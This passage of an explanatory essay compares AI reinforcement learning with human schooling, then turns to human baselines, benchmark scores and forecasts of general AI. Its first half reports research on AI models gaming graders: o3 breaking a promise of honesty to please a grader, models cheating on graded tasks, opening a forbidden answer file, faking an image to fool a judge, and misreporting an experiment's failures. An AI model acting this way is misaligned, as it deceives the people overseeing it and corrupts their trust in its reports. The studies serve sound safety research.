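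They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
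|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by nearly 70 in the late one. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, or set either group against European law, so later versions probably weren't just more easily influenced by whatever the documents contained.

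The result comes from one training run, though, and from a version of o3 that OpenAI never released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model, with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It is smaller and probably had much less of this training, so both results may be right.

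A model that tries to please the grader can still misjudge what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes models that realised they were in a safety test but wrongly concluded that it rewarded following every instruction, when they should have refused a dangerous one.

### Does cheating spread?

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks too. But when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the normal version does. The researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases only if the prompt made clear that a grader was watching.

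In an earlier experiment with the opposite result, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give cruel and dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. This didn't happen when the code was requested for a class on computer security. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may treat cheating in training as similarly excusable, so the habit doesn't spread to situations where the excuse doesn't apply. That is a guess, but it would explain both results.

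Children's cheating also depends heavily on the situation. In the 1920s Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, in games and at home. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between situations was about 0.2. Most of the children weren't simply honest or dishonest, and the same may be true of models.

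### Habits that travel with success

A habit doesn't need to cause success to become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation that the geneticist George Price developed to describe evolution. In its simplest form, if *p* is the share of attempts that show some trait,

change in p = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get higher rewards. Suppose a model begins 10 per cent of its attempts by working out what the grader checks, and these attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009, and the average reward is 0.51, so one round of selection raises the share from 10 to 11.8 per cent. In a small simulation where the reward did not depend directly on the trait, the trait spread when it happened to occur alongside good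 choices and declined when it occurred alongside bad ones. A trait that appeared in no attempt could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, takes a related approach and divides the change in a trait into separate training pressures that researchers can measure. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

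For example, if a developer splits 100,000 attempts evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10,000 attempts' worth of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100. A habit that helps in every environment gets practice from all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

Variety in training environments, which usually helps models generalise, may therefore also encourage them to study the grader. It could instead encourage them to check their own work, which also helps in every environment and which developers would welcome. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the number of environments. A direct test would add environments while holding the amount of computing constant, and measure how strongly the model sides with the grader.

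### Teaching to the test

Schools have long had the same difficulty. Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied an American school district that replaced its standard mathematics test. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next four years. But when the researchers gave pupils the old test again, they scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when teachers were preparing them for it. Much of the improvement was specific to the test that teachers were preparing pupils to take.

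Some teachers go beyond drilling and cheat. Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious patterns of answers in Chicago schools, such as a whole class getting the same run of hard questions right, and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating increased when the stakes rose.

In these cases the adults responded to the grades at least as much as the children did. Teaching to the test is therefore a lot like developers choosing training tasks that resemble benchmarks, and less like a model learning to please its grader.

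Rewarding test scores can also produce broader learning. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) ran a randomised trial in rural India in which teachers earned bonuses if their pupils improved in mathematics and language. After two years, these pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the control schools. They also did better in science and social studies, which didn't count towards the bonuses, and on questions designed to test understanding instead of memory. So the effect of grading depends on how much there is to learn and on whether teaching the subject is the easiest way to raise the score.

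### Certificates for drawing

A reward can also change how much someone wants to do the thing it rewards. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold star for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, with no certificates on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, while the others spent 17 to 18 per cent.

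Psychologists argued for decades about how generally rewards reduce people's interest in an activity. Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined 96 studies and concluded that rewards do little harm overall. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 and found that expected prizes and payments reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while praise increased it. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied that rewards can create interest in tasks people find dull. The two sides disagree more about what to emphasise than about the data. Both find that praise usually helps, and that a prize promised just for doing something enjoyable can make it less attractive afterwards.

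The surprise certificates did no harm, so the prize itself wasn't the problem. The children who expected a certificate had a reason to think they were drawing to get it. This is somewhat like the late version of o3, which kept or broke its promises depending on what it predicted the grader would reward. But a model has no free time in which we could see what it does for its own sake, and there is no good evidence that it has an interest in drawing or honesty that a reward could weaken. Training changes how likely a behaviour is, but in a child the reward also has to compete with reasons the child already had.

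### One grader or many

People's reasons for acting well, apart from the grade, often come from their relationships. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Israel that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Roughly twice as many parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. A likely explanation is that parents had been trying not to impose on the staff, and the fine made lateness look like a service they could buy. A grading scheme for people always adds to obligations they already have, and sometimes damages those obligations.

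People also have many judges, who want different things and may change their minds years later. A pupil who fools an examiner still has to deal with friends, colleagues and customers. Even in science, theories face many judges whose views can change. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* points out that in 1543 Copernicus's model of the solar system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one. A program that graded theories by their accuracy would have rejected it. Astronomers accepted it through argument and judgement long before 1838, when Friedrich Bessel measured the small yearly shift in a star's position that the theory required.

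A model in reinforcement learning usually faces one scoring process, which its developer designs. A poor design can do a lot of damage because nothing else in training corrects it, but the developer can change it far more easily than anyone can change what a society rewards. Developers' choices seem to matter a great deal. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found that the share of runs in which they cheated for a higher score ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

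A grader can assess how a model reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. Booth describes an experiment in which the company Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a small detector that looks for signs of cheating in a model's internal activity, and lowered the reward when it found them. The company reports that this sharply reduced cheating, though so far only in models about a three-hundredth the size of the largest.

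Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more tasks may not be enough, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will still get full marks. A teacher has the same trouble telling a pupil who likes the subject from one who only wants the marks, but can see who keeps reading about it after the exams are over.

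## What do human baselines and the data gap say about AI progress?

A model's score, like a pupil's exam mark, means little until we know how others did. Developers usually report a human baseline for comparison, but the same score can look brilliant or ordinary depending on which people set that baseline.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of candidates. Martínez (2024) found that this ranking compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would have ranked around the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and around the 48th among those who passed.

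### Who, how many and with what help

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should publish about a human baseline, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. The developer should also describe any differences between the human and model tests, and justify comparing a model's average with anything other than a human average. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

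*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three reports included several of the recommended details about their tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

A human baseline depends as much on people's practice as on their qualifications. The runner who trained his memory for digits would have set a baseline of 7 digits before training and 79 after. Time, pay and tools matter too, since people who are rushed, bored or without a computer may do much worse than they could. An average can also hide large differences between people. The beginners who learned Python in ten sessions scored from 1 to 92 per cent, so a model that scored 50 per cent would have easily beaten some of them and lost badly to others.

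### Two human scores for one grammar test

The human score on BLiMP, the grammar test used in the BabyLM competition, depends heavily on how people's judgements are summarised. For *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) collected 20 people's judgements on each of 335 pairs of sentences, five pairs for each of the test's 67 patterns. The judges were in the United States, described themselves as native speakers of English, and earned 25 cents for five judgements, or about $7.50 to $15 an hour.

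Individual judgements matched the official answer for 88.6 per cent of the pairs, and the majority's choice matched it for 96.4 per cent. GPT-BERT scored 86 per cent after training on 100 million words, so it made about 1.2 times as many errors as an individual and nearly four times as many as the majority.

A majority vote removes careless slips. If each judge had an independent 88.6 per cent chance of getting any pair right, the majority vote of 20 judges would be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 pairs. The actual majority vote disagreed with the official answer on 3.6 per cent, or about 12 of the 335. People's disagreements with the linguists who wrote the test must therefore cluster on particular sentences. Some of those sentences may sound fine to most speakers, in which case it is questionable to call the majority wrong.

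The way test items were selected also raised the human baseline somewhat. Warstadt and colleagues kept a pattern only if the majority agreed with the official answer on at least four of its five pairs, which led them to drop two patterns. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it removes the material on which people would have scored worst.

Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority score may be the better baseline, partly because each person judged only 335 pairs while a model has to judge 67,000. A small sample makes the human score less precise, but doesn't by itself make it too low. The better reason to use the majority score is that researchers usually want to know whether a model has learned English grammar, and a tired judge's slips are irrelevant to that. The individual score is better for asking whether a model could replace one human judge.

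Other versions of the test measure human performance in still other ways. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which introduces a Romanian version, reports that the Chinese version uses five people's choices for each pair it checks, while the Dutch and Turkish versions ask people to rate how acceptable sentences are. Researchers therefore can't compare "human performance" on BLiMP across languages as if it were one quantity.

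All these judges were adults, though BabyLM is meant to help explain how children learn. Bazin and colleagues defend the adult baseline by arguing that five-year-olds already process sentences much as adults do. That may be fair for a model trained on 50 million words, roughly what a five-year-old has heard, but it is much less fair for one trained on 10 million, which could be closer to what a toddler has heard.

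### From school pupil to PhD

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. This is the most popular version of the comparison between AI progress and a person growing up, and it relies heavily on what we know about people.

We can safely guess that someone with a doctorate in chemistry can also write a clear email and read a timetable. One reason is that human abilities are correlated. Spearman (1904) found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern in many different tests. Another reason is that people learn in a typical order, which schools enforce by making pupils pass one stage before they start the next. Even so, tests predict job performance only roughly. Sackett and colleagues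 (2022) estimated its correlation with general ability tests at about 0.3.

Models' abilities are also correlated. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a single underlying dimension accounted for most of the differences between language models on standard benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI similarly combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164. Both differences were small.

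These correlations support the school ladder less than they seem to. They mean that a model that beats other models at mathematics will probably beat them at coding too. But the ladder also assumes that a model with a PhD's score in one subject can do what people learn on the way to a PhD. The correlations would be just as strong if every model lacked the same ordinary skill.

Epoch gave models its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the criteria on average. The models were better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of their runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures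 as an important finding about the models, whereas a person able to design the experiment would usually have suspected the set-up first.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work. But Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, still fell short of the standard for employees.

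It is easy to exaggerate how uneven an AI model's abilities are. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the same model 7.2 per cent on the Legal Agent Benchmark. These scores don't establish that the model is worse at legal work than at academic questions, because the legal test may just be harder. We would need human scores on both tests to know whether the gap is unusual.

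Scoring rules can also make a model look weaker than it is. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, solved only 3 per cent of a set of long office tasks. A task counted as solved only if the model met every criterion. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 90 per cent of the time would meet all of them on 12 per cent of tasks.

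A low score may not measure ability. Fable 5.2 did badly on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending-machine business. It negotiated worse, paying 40 per cent more for its stock, but it had also recognised the test. It suspected that its suppliers' collapses and its customers' complaints were traps, so it placed small orders and missed bulk discounts. A person who thought a job interview was a trick might be just as cautious.

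### Paid work as a baseline

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by using work that clients have already paid for. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work on each project with the version a professional delivered, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' total value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

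| Date | Best agent reported | Share of projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 13 months, the score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent, or from 6 to 99 of the 240 projects. No child's progress looks much like that. The rise is also hard to dismiss as practice for exams, because the projects are so varied and the evaluators judge finished work.

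Some of the increase came from a better setup. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

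The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. Each project has one professional's work as its standard, so the human score is 100 per cent by definition. A second freelancer given the same instructions would presumably fall short on some projects. No single freelancer works in all 23 fields the index covers, so one person attempting all 240 projects would probably fail most of them. The model that scored 41.3 per cent was therefore compared with a large group of specialists, each working in their own trade.

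Across the index's projects, the time a project took people also did not predict whether the agents could do it. Human time is a common measure of a task's difficulty for AI, and it works fairly well in programming. But a model may succeed at a 30-hour data project and fail at a three-hour drawing, whereas a pupil who can write a 20-page report can almost certainly write a short one.

Developers also cannot yet replace the human evaluators cheaply. The Decoder reports that an AI judge ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score nearly three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was still flawed. A judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model.

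### A missing idea, so a long wait?

Human baselines describe what models can do now. Models need tens of thousands of times more text than humans do, and people often use this data gap to predict what models will do later. They have drawn at least four incompatible conclusions from it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

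Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI forecasts, concludes that AGI is not close. Bouchard's premises are that people learn and generalise far better than models do, that current methods lack something fundamental, that more scale won't supply it, and that nobody knows what would.

The premise about scale has some support. If reinforcement learning takes half of a model's training computation, then doing ten times as much of it multiplies the total computation by 5.5, and doing a hundred times as much multiplies it by about 50. Companies can't make increases like that often. But they can make the training more varied or more efficient, so the computation needed for more of the same training isn't a limit on progress.

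A larger problem is the inference that a solution won't come soon because nobody knows how to build one yet. Not knowing the solution is poor evidence of how long it will take to find. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became a central part of training at all the leading companies in about a year, during 2025, and a better way of learning could spread as quickly once someone had a working version. The conclusion also assumes that AGI must learn as efficiently as a person does. Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, yet their results on freelance projects improved enormously over the past year.

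### Or a missing idea that makes AGI cheap?

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that something important is missing, and finds this alarming. If the brain uses a much better learning method, somebody might discover it and build AGI with little warning. Byrnes guesses that a machine as capable and as fast as a person would need only about one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. If so, companies and governments that expect AGI to require a giant data centre would be watching the wrong places.

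Besides its premise about data, Byrnes's argument assumes that the brain does only a modest amount of computation. Byrnes says that this estimate, more than sample efficiency, is the reason to expect AGI to be cheap. The estimate is very uncertain, since Carlsmith (2020) found that matching the brain could take anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. A good gaming graphics card performs roughly 10^14, so it could be ten times more powerful than necessary or a thousand times too weak.

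The best objection is that known ways of saving data usually require extra computation, as EfficientZero's imagined moves and Kim and colleagues' averaged networks did. If the missing idea works the same way, AI would need less data but more computing capacity. Byrnes can reply that the brain manages with little data and little computation, but that depends on the uncertain estimate of how much the brain computes.

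Training time is a weaker objection to sudden progress. A machine that learned at human speed would need 18 years to reach an adult's level on one such card, but only 18 weeks if the work could be divided among 52 of them without loss of efficiency.

Bouchard and Byrnes disagree less than their difference in tone suggests, because an unknown discovery could be decades away and still make AGI cheap when it arrives. The data gap gives some reason to think there is something to discover, but we can't use it to estimate when the discovery will come or how much the resulting AGI will cost.

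### Or no missing idea at all?

Another view is that most of the data gap comes from unfair comparisons. These leave out people's inherited abilities and earlier experience, the sights and sounds that children get along with words, and how much smaller most networks are than a brain.

Self-driving cars best illustrate the point about size. The network has to fit in the car's computer, and Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, about 3,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. Part of the enormous mileage may be compensating for a small network. If so, the teenager's quick progress is weaker evidence that humans have a better way of learning.

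On this view, existing methods can close most of the remaining gap, though they usually need more computation. Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised only inside its own simulation of the game. If similar methods worked for language models, AGI would not require a revolutionary idea, though it would still need a lot of computing power.

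Models learn slowly even after pretraining, as they did with Gleam, and this is the hardest fact to explain under this view. The scaling-law calculations also suggest that size accounts for only a small part of the gap. Minecraft has fixed rules, and 2,500 hours is far more than a new player needs. Nobody has yet combined these methods into a system that learns language, physical skills and office work from as little data as a person does.

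The view is therefore right about some famous comparisons, especially driving, but too optimistic about the gap as a whole. Its supporters can still argue that even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, they could take over a great deal of work, because a company has to train a model only once.

### Paying once for billions of uses

Patel bases a fourth argument on this. He thinks the gap is real and larger models won't close it, but that it matters much less commercially in a model than it would in a person. Someone who had to read every public program on the internet before writing a good one would reach retirement age before finishing, and even after that could work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading in months, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

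The arithmetic is simple. If training costs *C*, the model serves *N* sessions and each session costs *c* to run, then

cost per session = C/N + c

A training run that cost $1 billion would add 10 cents to the cost of each session if it were spread over 10 billion sessions. Training data can be spread over copies of a model in the same way. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens used 54,000 times as much text as a person takes in by age 18, but if 54,000 copies are running, that is the same amount of text per copy as for one person. With a million copies, it is about 15 million tokens each, roughly what a person takes in in a year.

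This works only for skills that many people need. If teaching a model a task costs $1 million, that is 10 cents per person when 10 million people use the skill, but $20,000 per person when only the 50 employees of one company need it. Epoch's house style for charts is a skill that few people need. A new designer learns it from examples in the first few weeks, whereas Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples and still produced a cluttered chart.

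Patel accepts this limit. He thinks that common tasks are easy to train for in advance, while some jobs, including software engineering, bring unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. How much the limit matters depends on how far models can learn to handle such problems from their input, which takes few resources and no training run. Patel's argument is the most convincing of the four about the next few years because it relies least on guesses about undiscovered methods. It doesn't settle whether models will ever learn a new job the way a person does.

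### What copies can do that people can't

Human expertise is slow to duplicate. A surgeon who has spent 15 years training can teach a student, but the student will also need years. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes. An internet connection of 10 gigabits a second can transmit it in a little over two hours, and the copy has every skill the original had.

A copy of a model also has all of the model's weaknesses. Twenty people judging grammar together did better than one person because many of their mistakes were different. Twenty copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake, so taking a vote among them may help much less. If a company replaces 1,000 accountants with 1,000 copies of one model, an error that one accountant in a thousand would have made could appear in none of the accounts or in all of them.

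Copies of a model can also practise at the same time. AlphaStar, the Google DeepMind program that reached the top rank of players at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, accumulated about 13,300 years of play in 44 days of training, by one estimate. A person has to play one game after another, so the time they spend learning roughly tracks how much they have practised. Training time can greatly understate how much a model has practised, so knowing that it learned something in six weeks is almost no help in judging how efficiently it learned.

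Parallel work on a single project is more familiar, since companies employ thousands of people. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write an operating system that starts up on a laptop. If 1,000 agents worked the whole time, they did about 22 years of continuous work in total. A human baseline for such a result would have to be a team of programmers, with the team's size and working time specified.

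What people really can't do is merge what they have learned. During training, many machines run copies of a model on different examples. Each copy calculates how the weights should change, and the training program averages the results:

change in weights = −η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

Here *g₁* to *g_K* are the slopes of the error that the *K* copies calculated, and *η* is the step size. Every copy then has the same new weights, which reflect examples it never processed itself. The nearest human equivalent is people telling each other what they have learned, which works well for facts but badly for skills such as riding a bicycle.

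Ordinary use doesn't pool experience in this way. Two copies of a released model that help different customers with the same problem learn nothing from each other unless somebody saves and shares their notes, so a million copies can each make the same discovery and lose it. A developer could collect the conversations and train on them, but it would need permission to use them, a way to tell good lessons from bad ones, and a way to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew.
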